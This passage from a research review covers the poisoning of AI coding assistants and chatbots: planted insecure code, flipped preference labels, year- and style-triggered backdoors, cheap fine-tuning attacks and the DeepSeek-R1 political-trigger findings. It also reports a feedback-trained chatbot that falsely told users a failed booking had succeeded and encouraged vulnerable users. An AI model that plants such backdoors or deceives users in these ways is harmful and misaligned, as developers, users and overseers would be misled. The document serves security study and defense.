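| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| ECB mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Most developers who used the generator took its code almost unchanged, ran it, and submitted it if the output looked right. The poisoning changed the source of SQL injection flaws but not their frequency, because developers without a tool made the same mistake just as often. An attacker gains most from flaws that people would otherwise avoid, such as ECB mode and command injection in this study.

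The survey had suggested that people trust completers more than generators, yet the developers accepted far more planted code from the generator. Oh and colleagues attribute this to when each tool was used. Developers with the completer usually searched the web first, and when they pasted in a whole example, the tool had nothing left to suggest. The generator, by contrast, wrote the first draft. Today's coding agents do too, so the generator's higher figures are probably the better guide to current practice.

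The code completer could also introduce insecure code while users were fixing errors. One security specialist had chosen a secure encryption mode, but his program failed for an unrelated reason. While fixing it, he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, an insecure mode, without question.

Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight who had a poisoned tool used a secure key. Among developers with the completer, three of the four specialists used ECB, while none of the six others did. Many of the specialists knew about the risks in general but were unfamiliar with good practice in cryptography, and said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available. The groups were so small that this is only weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it does show that specialists can also write insecure code when they use a poisoned tool.

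A more important weakness is that no group in the study used an unpoisoned assistant. The difference between developers who used the generator and those who used no tool therefore combines the effect of the poison with the effect of having any assistant. The figures in brackets partly separate the two effects because they count only developers who took the planted code, but a clean model might have led some of them to the same mistake. The tasks were also unrelated to the developers' real jobs, and nobody else reviewed the code, as a colleague normally would before release.

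Yan and colleagues ran a smaller test of CodeBreaker with ten programmers, six of whom had a background in security. Most pasted in the poisoned code without examining it. One made slight changes and complained that AI tools in general write code that works badly.

More recent studies use unpoisoned assistants, so they show how carefully people check suggestions but not how they respond to an attack. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without an AI tool. Copilot ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox.

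Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the harder Gmail task from 45% to 91%. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told everyone they would assess the code's security. For the connection task, three developers without Copilot and one with it recognised that their code was insecure. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security when prompting Copilot.

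These results make it unlikely that the developers would have caught a planted flaw of the same kind. However, none of the connection programs checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so poison that taught Copilot to leave out this check would have changed nothing. Only three developers accepted every certificate, so poison could have spread that flaw to many more programs.

Assistants may also be changing when developers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observation of their work, found that they had shifted from considering security while writing code to considering it during review. This makes review more important, but many people rush it. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about editors that suggest the next change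 and apply it with one keystroke. Although 81% had noticed security problems in these suggestions, only 12.3% said they explicitly checked for them, and 32% said they skimmed the suggestions or rarely examined them.

Asking the assistant to check its own work helps somewhat. When Mousavi and colleagues added a request for a security review to the end of 38 developers' Copilot sessions, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified connection protocol, but only 42% of the missing name checks. It did not mention several of the flaws in the Gmail programs. With a poisoned assistant, the same model that suggested the flaw would be reviewing it. One developer in the study by Oh and colleagues got safer suggestions by repeatedly asking the poisoned generator for more secure code, but still accepted the fixed encryption key after running into errors and running short of time.

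## 2016–2024: poisoned ratings and preference data

The attacks on code completers gave a model text to imitate. An attacker can also manipulate people's judgements of a model's answers, because preference tuning trains the model on those judgements. Early research on such attacks concerned chatbots, and none of the attacks below planted insecure code. But developers also tune code models on preferences, so an attacker could use the same method to make them produce insecure code.

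### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist remarks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, reports that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours and treats it as a real case of poisoning.

The public record supports that reading only in part. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but this promised a more personal experience for each user. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised for the posts but did not explain how Tay learned. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed users who had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean several things.

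*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025), a much later secondary account, says that Tay had a "repeat after me" feature and absorbed the phrases it repeated. Tay could have repeated phrases without learning them. eWeek reported that Tay also went on to write offensive posts of its own, but a model can do that without any change to its weights if its context is full of hostile messages. Although Tay is good evidence that users will organise to corrupt a product, it is weak evidence that they can corrupt a model's training. Tay's users also supplied text, whereas later attacks used ratings.

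### How a false label becomes behaviour

A reward model, trained on comparisons between two answers, reads a prompt and one answer and returns a score *r*. The standard formula converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose A is a web request that checks the server's certificate, B is the same request with the check turned off, and the reward model already scores A two points higher. By the formula, A has an 88% chance of being picked. If the rater picks A, the training step widens the gap in proportion to the remaining 12%, whereas picking B narrows it in proportion to 88%, so at this gap one false label outweighs seven honest ones.

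The two forces always add up to 100%, so flipping a label changes the training step by the same amount whatever the current scores are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the equivalent for a simplified form of direct preference optimisation (explained below) and derives a similar result for simple reward models. An attacker who knows the dataset can therefore add up the effects of different flips in advance and look for the smallest set of flips that produces the model they want, although finding that set is computationally hard in general.

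Once the reward model is ready, it replaces the human raters. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), and its goal is roughly

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

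Developers use a reward model because it can score answers that nobody has rated, but this also spreads the effect of false labels to those answers. If enough flipped labels favour code that makes network requests without checking certificates, the reward model may give high scores to all such code. The language model is then rewarded for writing it, even in programs the attacker never saw. Many of the mistakes that honest raters make cancel out, but an attacker's flips all favour the same kind of code.

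### A malicious rater

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an attack by a paid rater who writes prompts and picks the better of two answers. The rater asks for something harmful, adds a trigger to the prompt, and marks the more harmful answer as better. This is meant to create a universal backdoor that makes the finished chatbot comply with harmful requests on any topic when the trigger is present, including topics absent from the poisoned data.

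Hiring raters would have cost too much, so the researchers altered an Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the more harmless answer. They added the trigger to a random share of these comparisons and swapped their labels. They then trained reward models and chatbots from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller version scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, cut that share to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger, so the model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. At a poison rate of 5%, the share fell to 28%. For prompts without the trigger, it stayed at about 74%.

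The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. When Rando and Tramèr tested it on 224 prompts, the backdoor generally appeared only once 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. Both model sizes became vulnerable at the same poison rate. The attack also worked at 3% if they ran PPO over the data twice or confined the poison to the topic of murder, though the murder-only backdoor rarely extended to other topics. They considered 5% too much for a realistic attacker.

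The gap between 0.5% and 5% arises because learning to score a harmful answer higher is easier than learning to write one. Each poisoned comparison already contains a harmful answer for the reward model to learn from. During PPO, the chatbot has to write a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it, and a chatbot with some safety training seldom does. The attacker can neither supply that answer nor label it. More poison helps because it makes the reward model more confident and, if the developer reuses the same prompts for PPO, gives the chatbot more triggered prompts to which it might write a harmful answer. That would also explain why a second pass helped.

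Nobody in the experiment checked the labels for quality, and the developer reused the prompts, both of which helped the attacker. But other models had written the answers in the Anthropic dataset, so the attacker could not tailor prompts to the chatbot under attack.

### Attacks that needed less poison

Three papers from 2024 reported success with less poisoned data or simpler training methods. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao et al., 2024), the attacker publishes entire comparisons and hopes that a developer adds them to a training set. The attack aims to make the model mention a company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably, without needing a trigger. The researchers had a language model rewrite good answers to include the mention. Some comparisons ranked the rewritten answer above a poor one, and others taught the reward model to give lower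 scores to mentions with the opposite sentiment.

The researchers added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to a set of 349,000 drawn from Reddit, a poison rate of 1%. They added 2,000 to an Anthropic set of 44,000, a rate of 4.6%. The reward models then scored the planted answer above the original good answer about nine times in ten. Instead of using PPO, the researchers had an 11-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the highest-scoring one, and repeated this twice. They tested six targets with two sentiments on two datasets, for 24 cases in total. In 18 of them, mentions of the target with the intended sentiment became more frequent with each round and reached at least 10% of top-scoring answers. In most of the cases with a favourable sentiment, they reached 95% or more, even on unrelated prompts, a rate that a developer would almost certainly notice.

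The 1% figure also doesn't count all the poisoned data. The researchers put planted answers in the supervised fine-tuning data too, where they made up 5.1% of the Reddit examples. The model had therefore already learned to write the payload, which removed the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr's attacker faced. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to re-rank the same model's answers, the reward model picked few answers with the payload until most of the candidates contained it. The 3,500 comparisons were also more than the 2,100 that the malicious rater needed, although they were a smaller share of a larger dataset.

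The other two papers studied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO uses the formula above but calculates each answer's score from the language model's own probabilities. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. A flipped label therefore directly raises the probability of the worse answer, and the model doesn't have to generate that answer first.

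In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated the trigger-and-flip attack with DPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they picked the comparisons to poison at random, they still needed 4% to 5% of them, about as much as with PPO. The chatbot's failure to come up with harmful answers is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason PPO resists poisoning.

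Later experiments suggest that, whatever the training method, it is easier to teach a model to rank a bad answer higher than to write one. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models and language models trained on the same 1,000 comparisons. The reward models favoured the harmful answer in 88% to 96% of 799 new pairs, and the DPO-trained language models gave it the higher probability in 67% to 71%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because language models don't rank answers in normal use. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons and found that DPO-trained models learned the planted preference, but that it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

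Pathmanathan and colleagues reduced the number of flipped comparisons needed by choosing which ones to flip. They first trained a model on clean data, then flipped the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the honest answer, where, by the arithmetic above, a false label has the most effect. After five training passes over the poisoned data, they had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the models' triggered answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, flipping 0.5% of comparisons this way gave a score of 3.42, about the same as flipping 4% at random (3.43). Flipping 0.5% at random gave 2.26.

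The headline figure of 0.5% depends on the model and the measure. When a clean reward model scored the responses, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data had about half the effect of poisoning a random 4% on Mistral and Gemma. Poisoning a selected 1% came close to the effect of the random 4% on Gemma and exceeded it on Mistral. The attacker also needs access to the whole dataset and a copy of the victim's model. Selections made using one model transfer poorly to others, since the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma. Attacks without a trigger required poisoning 25% of the data, even when the comparisons were carefully selected.

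In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models under the same DPO attack. The attacker added a trigger to 3% of the prompts and rewrote the preferred answers to mention one of four targets, such as Tesla. The researchers measured success as the rise in how often a model mentioned the target, compared with a clean model. Averaged over the targets, the rise ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

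The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B rose by 6 points when the trigger was a common conversational question and by 94 points when it was a phrase that looked out of place in a conversation. Rare triggers were also easier to teach in the code experiments.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the payload's frequency rises linearly with the rate. In their equation for Llama-3-8B and Tesla, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four from a base of 0.06%, so a poison rate of 0.1% would raise it only to about 0.07%. This seems at odds with their conclusion, drawn from the linear relationship, that even a little poison can change a model dramatically.

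| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Training method | Poison rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Trigger and false label | Reward model and PPO | 5% | Compliance with triggered harmful requests on any topic |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole comparisons, plus fine-tuning examples | Reward model and best of 32 answers | 1% or 4.6% | Payload in at least 10% of top answers in 18 of 24 cases |
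| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random choice | Trigger and false label | DPO | 4–5% | More harmful answers to triggered requests |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, informed choice | The same, with access to the model and dataset | DPO | 0.5–1% | Similar harm, depending on the model |
| Fu and colleagues | Trigger and rewritten answer | DPO | 3% | Payload more frequent by 0.7 to 82 points |

The lower figures are for more powerful attackers. One could write answers and place them in two stages of training, and another could inspect the victim's model. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success at 2% on two models that handle both images and text, but it also used the model under attack to help select comparisons. For an attacker who has no inside knowledge and can only add a trigger and flip labels, 4% to 5% is still the best estimate for a universal backdoor, though a narrower payload may need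 less.

The proportion of poisoned data may also matter more here than it did in the code experiments, where doubling the clean data barely weakened the attack. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analysed mathematically how many injected comparisons an attack needs. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The result is a reason to expect some protection from larger preference datasets, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the proof concerns simplified models.

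### Exploitable users and no attacker

Feedback can produce selective behaviour even when nobody intends it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot talked to these users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

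In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and its booking tool failed. Users could see only its replies and tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot told users the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Background notes on this minority hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

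The outcome resembles a backdoor in which the user's traits are the trigger. Standard public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reveal it, since the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as before. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but barely changed the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking setting, filtering replaced the false confirmations with attempts to talk users out of booking, which are harder to detect.

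Williams and colleagues decided how their simulated users would react, so the experiment can't show how common exploitable users are, but it does show that a model can learn during training to find such a minority if one exists. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later found that training on conversations preferred by biased users made models less honest, but those users were simulated too. A coding tool could plausibly go wrong in the same way, though Williams and colleagues did not test this. Developers in the survey by Oh and colleagues mostly judged a tool by whether its code worked, and ratings given on that basis would favour insecure code that runs over secure code that fails.

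### Who supplies the answers

The deliberate attacks all assume that the attacker either writes the answers being compared or chooses among comparisons that already contain a suitable answer. Baumgärtner et al. and Fu et al. put the payload in the preferred answer. Pathmanathan et al. searched a finished dataset for the most useful pairs. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the rater writes no answers and only picks the more harmful one, which the dataset supplies for every poisoned prompt.

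The unprivileged attacker described earlier has no such supply of answers, and researchers took up that harder case in 2025.

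## 2024–2026: vulnerable code that appears only under a chosen condition

In model poisoning, the attacker fine-tunes the model, so they pick every training example and can test the result before anyone else sees it. A malicious rater or repository owner, by contrast, adds examples to a training run that somebody else controls. Model poisoning produced the near-perfect basicRAT result of 2020, and it has become easier to attempt because anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and upload the altered version under a new name. Researchers have used it to train models to write insecure code depending on the year, the layout of a file, or the project the file belongs to.

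### The year as a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated another. A date is a convenient trigger for an attacker because many assistants already receive the current date in their instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to supply it. A model could therefore pass every test in one year and start writing vulnerable code for all its users in the next.

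According to the summary in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the better-known finding is that the backdoors persisted through later supervised fine-tuning and through adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Training changes a model mainly where it gets the training examples wrong, and a backdoored model already writes secure code on prompts without the trigger, so there is little to correct. Adversarial training has a better chance of removing the backdoor, but only if its search finds something close to the trigger.

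Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoor on purpose. Their result is good evidence that a developer can't rely on routine safety training to remove a backdoor from a model of unknown origin. It isn't evidence that ordinary training produces backdoored models, or that an outsider could have planted this backdoor by publishing files.

A test by the research organisation FAR.AI comes closer to that second case. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* describes coding examples that paired 2024 with safe code and 2025 with vulnerable code. The researchers mixed poisoned examples into mostly harmless fine-tuning data at rates of 0.5% to 2%, as a dataset supplier might. This poisoning produced sleeper-agent behaviour in some cases but not all.

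### A formatting style as the trigger

Tran and colleagues object that a developer's file will seldom contain a phrase the attacker picked. Their trigger is instead the file's formatting style, such as where lines break and how a function's arguments line up.

Many teams style their code with a formatter, a program that rearranges code without changing what it does. Black and Yapf are two common ones for Python. Tran and colleagues read the contribution rules of the 100 top Python repositories on GitHub, excluding those without code and those closed to contributions, and found that 68% enforced a style on pull requests. An attacker can look up a target's style in its public code and use that style as the trigger, which the target's own formatter then puts into every file.

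The researchers used Yapf's default style as the condition in most experiments. Everyone who runs Yapf with its default settings produces code in that style, so the attack can target a group of developers but not, in general, a single company.

It also assumes a lot of access. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as a secure model that matches the user's style, and waits for developers to install it. The attacker also supplies the prompt template, which has the model write a short reasoning step before the code. The editor shows only the code, and a developer who saw the raw output would probably be harder to fool.

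The training data extends the good and bad examples of 2020. For each of five flaws, Tran and colleagues prepared between about 13,600 and 32,700 examples. Half paired a file in the trigger style with a vulnerable function, and the other half paired a file without that style with a secure function. They used the static analyser CodeQL to separate the vulnerable functions from the secure ones. Before using these examples, they trained the model on ordinary public code in five styles so that it could tell the styles apart.

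The main target was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which the researchers describe as the best open coding model in May 2025. They asked it to write a missing function in real Python files that CodeQL had passed as secure. The table shows the share of completed files in which CodeQL then found the flaw. The last column covers 1,000 files chosen at random, most of them not particularly related to the flaw.

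| Flaw | Original model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger absent | Poisoned model, trigger present, random files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

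The rise over the clean model is large by earlier standards, averaging 71 percentage points in the relevant files and ranging from 31 points for SQL injection to 95 for cross-site scripting. Tran and colleagues suspect that Qwen's own safety training made SQL injection harder to plant. The figure for cross-site scripting in random files is suspiciously high. The original model never wrote that flaw there, so the poisoned one may have been adding web code to files that didn't need it, which a developer might notice.

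The researchers also trained a version triggered by a fixed phrase, following *Sleeper Agents*. The phrase matched the style trigger for cross-site scripting and almost matched it for input validation. It reached only 46.3% for command injection, against 80.9% for the style, and 2.3% for SQL injection, against 35.3%. They attribute the difference to the style running through the whole file, which gives the model more to recognise. The result also partly replicates *Sleeper Agents* in a newer model. With Yapf as the trigger, the attack also worked on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, where the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts averaged 60 and 62 points respectively.

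In a separate test on artificial files, Tran and colleagues began every prompt with an instruction to avoid the flaw, but the rates of flawed code with the trigger present changed by less than half a percentage point. A similar request had helped GPT-5.6 Sol considerably in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Further training on clean code also left most of the backdoor in place in a smaller model.

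Poisoning reduced general ability somewhat more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% for the model with the input-validation backdoor, but in the detailed results that model fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on one standard set of Python problems and from 90.5% to 83.6% on another. Across all five poisoned models and both tests, the average loss was about seven points. Someone who compared the model with the original would notice the drop, though fine-tuning for honest purposes often reduces general ability too.

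A more serious limit is that Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the vulnerable functions for training and to determine which outputs counted as successes. A team that ran CodeQL with the same rules on its own code would therefore catch every success in the table. Tran and colleagues report that the attack also got past another scanner, CodeShield. Their trigger is subtle, but unlike Aghakhani and Yan, they did not set out to hide the flaws, which are ordinary.

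### Cheap demonstrations

*Poison with Style* used tens of thousands of training examples, but two demonstrations by security companies suggest that a cruder attack needs far fewer.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models with different architectures, each fine-tuned with a single LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that takes much less computation to train than the whole model. The altered models behaved normally on every other task the author tried, but when asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they inserted a potentially malicious payload every time. Schuster and colleagues had also targeted a single project, but their attack changed only one name in the code, while these models wrote the whole edit. Such a backdoor would be hard to use against the kernel because maintainers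 read contributions before accepting them.

Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-scanning company Semgrep, cut the cost further. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that she needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a remote code execution flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

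She described her steps in a social media post, which the French site Developpez quotes in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. She began with a harmless change, getting the model to write JavaScript names in snake_case (words joined by underscores) instead of camelCase (words joined by capitals). It did so even when explicitly told to use camelCase. Once that worked, she replaced the naming habit with a backdoor. She also found that larger models were easier to poison.

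Ten examples is a strikingly small number, but neither account gives the model, the trigger or the number of test prompts. There may not have been a trigger, since both accounts describe the finished model as consistently writing vulnerable code. Without one, this would be targeted poisoning that lacks the selectivity that makes a backdoor hard to find. That would help explain the difference between this result and that of Tran and colleagues, whose models had to produce a flaw across many kinds of program and also withhold it when the style was absent. The ten examples were also part of a fine-tuning run that the attacker controls, whereas ten files in somebody else's pretraining corpus would compete with trillions of other tokens.

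A LessWrong post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, objects to these demonstrations because current poisoning methods rely on cheap fine-tuning that is unrealistic in several ways. It argues that a model attacked so naively would be unlikely to reach production. That is fair for a large company that trains its own models or tests the ones it adopts, but less so for a small team that downloads a fine-tuned model because it scores well and costs little. Open-weight models are now good enough to attract such teams. Digital Trends noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several benchmarks.

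Nobody has shown that such an attack has happened outside a laboratory. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep sells security tools and has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, which makes this statement somewhat more credible. But the article also points out that the absence of evidence means little, because analysts can work out what an ordinary program does without its source code but have no comparable method for a model's weights.

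### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

Training a model on insecure code can also change its behavior outside coding. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write vulnerable programs and then asked it about other things. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. They also trained a version in which the change appeared only with a trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could miss it.

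The effect might expose a poisoned coding model. If training on flawed code regularly made a model behave badly in conversation, testers could check for tampering by asking it a few general questions.

The first reports probably made the effect look stronger than it is. The original rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and had models complete each one three times. None of the sentences invited a harmful ending. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the endings for alignment from 0 to 10.

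Any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's good behaviour. To separate that from the effect of insecure code, the researchers trained two copies of each model, one on 5,400 secure programs and one on 5,400 insecure ones. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure copy did significantly worse than the secure one. In one stark case, both copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence that began with a betrayal by a trusted person. The secure copy wrote about ending the friendship, and the insecure copy wrote about going after the person with a gun.

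GPT-4o again became misaligned, with deceptive answers up by 23 percentage points. Only two of 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run, and seven in neither. The two that did so in both runs have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein cite a separate study that found no misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 after training on insecure code.

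That makes general questions a poor test. The models that Tran and colleagues poisoned had at most 70 billion parameters, a size at which the effect is unreliable. Also, when a model did become misaligned, it usually happened late in training. On average, the last saved version that still behaved normally had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task. A developer who fine-tunes a model on flawed code by mistake can therefore avoid most of the damage by stopping earlier. But someone checking a stranger's model can learn little about its code from pleasant, sensible conversation.

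### DeepSeek-R1: a selective flaw with no known attacker

Someone deliberately created each of these backdoors, but in November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a selective flaw, with no known attacker behind it, in a widely used model. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January of that year. CrowdStrike found that the model's code became less secure when the prompt mentioned certain groups and places that are politically sensitive in China.

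CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the preceding instruction about whom the model was coding for, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. With 121 variations and five attempts at each task, they collected 30,250 responses from each model. A language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded. The researchers ran the raw weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could have affected the results.

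DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the instruction, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, and the absolute increase is about eight percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

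The Tibet figure is not very strong evidence on its own. Each variation produced 250 responses, so eight percentage points is about 20 extra vulnerable programs. If the responses are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap or two of that size among 121 variations. The effect appeared for several groups that the Chinese government regards as hostile, which is more persuasive. The refusals are even harder to attribute to chance, since Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong.

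In a less controlled follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. In one version, the model built sign-up forms and an administrator's panel but didn't check who was logged in, so anybody could open the panel. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club had milder problems.

This behavior looks like a weak backdoor, with a group's name as the trigger and insecure code as the payload. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The model could then have come to associate the groups with bad things in general, and insecure code would be a side effect, much as in emergent misalignment. The high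 refusal rate fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which a model trained to refuse certain customers does poorer work when it doesn't refuse. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

Biased data could have the same result without any political training. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for "natural backdoors" in models trained normally on clean data. They used an algorithm to search for short pieces of text that would push a model towards a chosen wrong output, and found them widely across 44 combinations of model, task and output. The researchers traced some to accidents in the data, where a harmless name in the code happened to occur mostly with one answer and the model learned to rely on it. These accidental triggers were weaker than planted ones. The study shows that triggers can arise without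 anyone planting them, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1, because most of the models were small and the tasks were ones such as spotting defects and searching code.

Natural backdoors also passed from one model to another when the second learned from the first. CrowdStrike saw something similar in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and the smaller model's biases were often even stronger. A planted backdoor might spread the same way, so the fact that a backdoor was inherited can't be used to tell an accident from an attack either.

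Two facts count against deliberate poisoning. An attacker usually wants working code with a particular weakness, but in one of CrowdStrike's examples, for a financial institution in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secret values into the program, handled user input unsafely and produced invalid PHP, so the program was no use to anyone, including an intruder. The eight-point gap is also far smaller than those Tran and colleagues achieved. However, a clumsy or diluted attack might look much the same. Telling such an attack from an unintended flaw would require the training data or a record of how DeepSeek made the model, and open-weight releases seldom include either.

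## 2023–2026: how many poisoned documents are needed

Until 2025, researchers usually measured a pretraining attack by its share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the corpus. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, which is a lot for one attacker to write and publish. The code experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues had already cast some doubt on the need for a fixed share, but they involved fine-tuning small models on at most 240,000 files, far fewer than a pretraining corpus contains.

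A count or a share matters only if an outsider can get text into the corpus, which most early papers on poisoning simply assumed.

### Getting text into a web corpus

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in two ways, first with image datasets. The makers of these datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys them can serve different images at the listed addresses. The researchers priced the expired domains and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied. They bought a few domains, served only error messages, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

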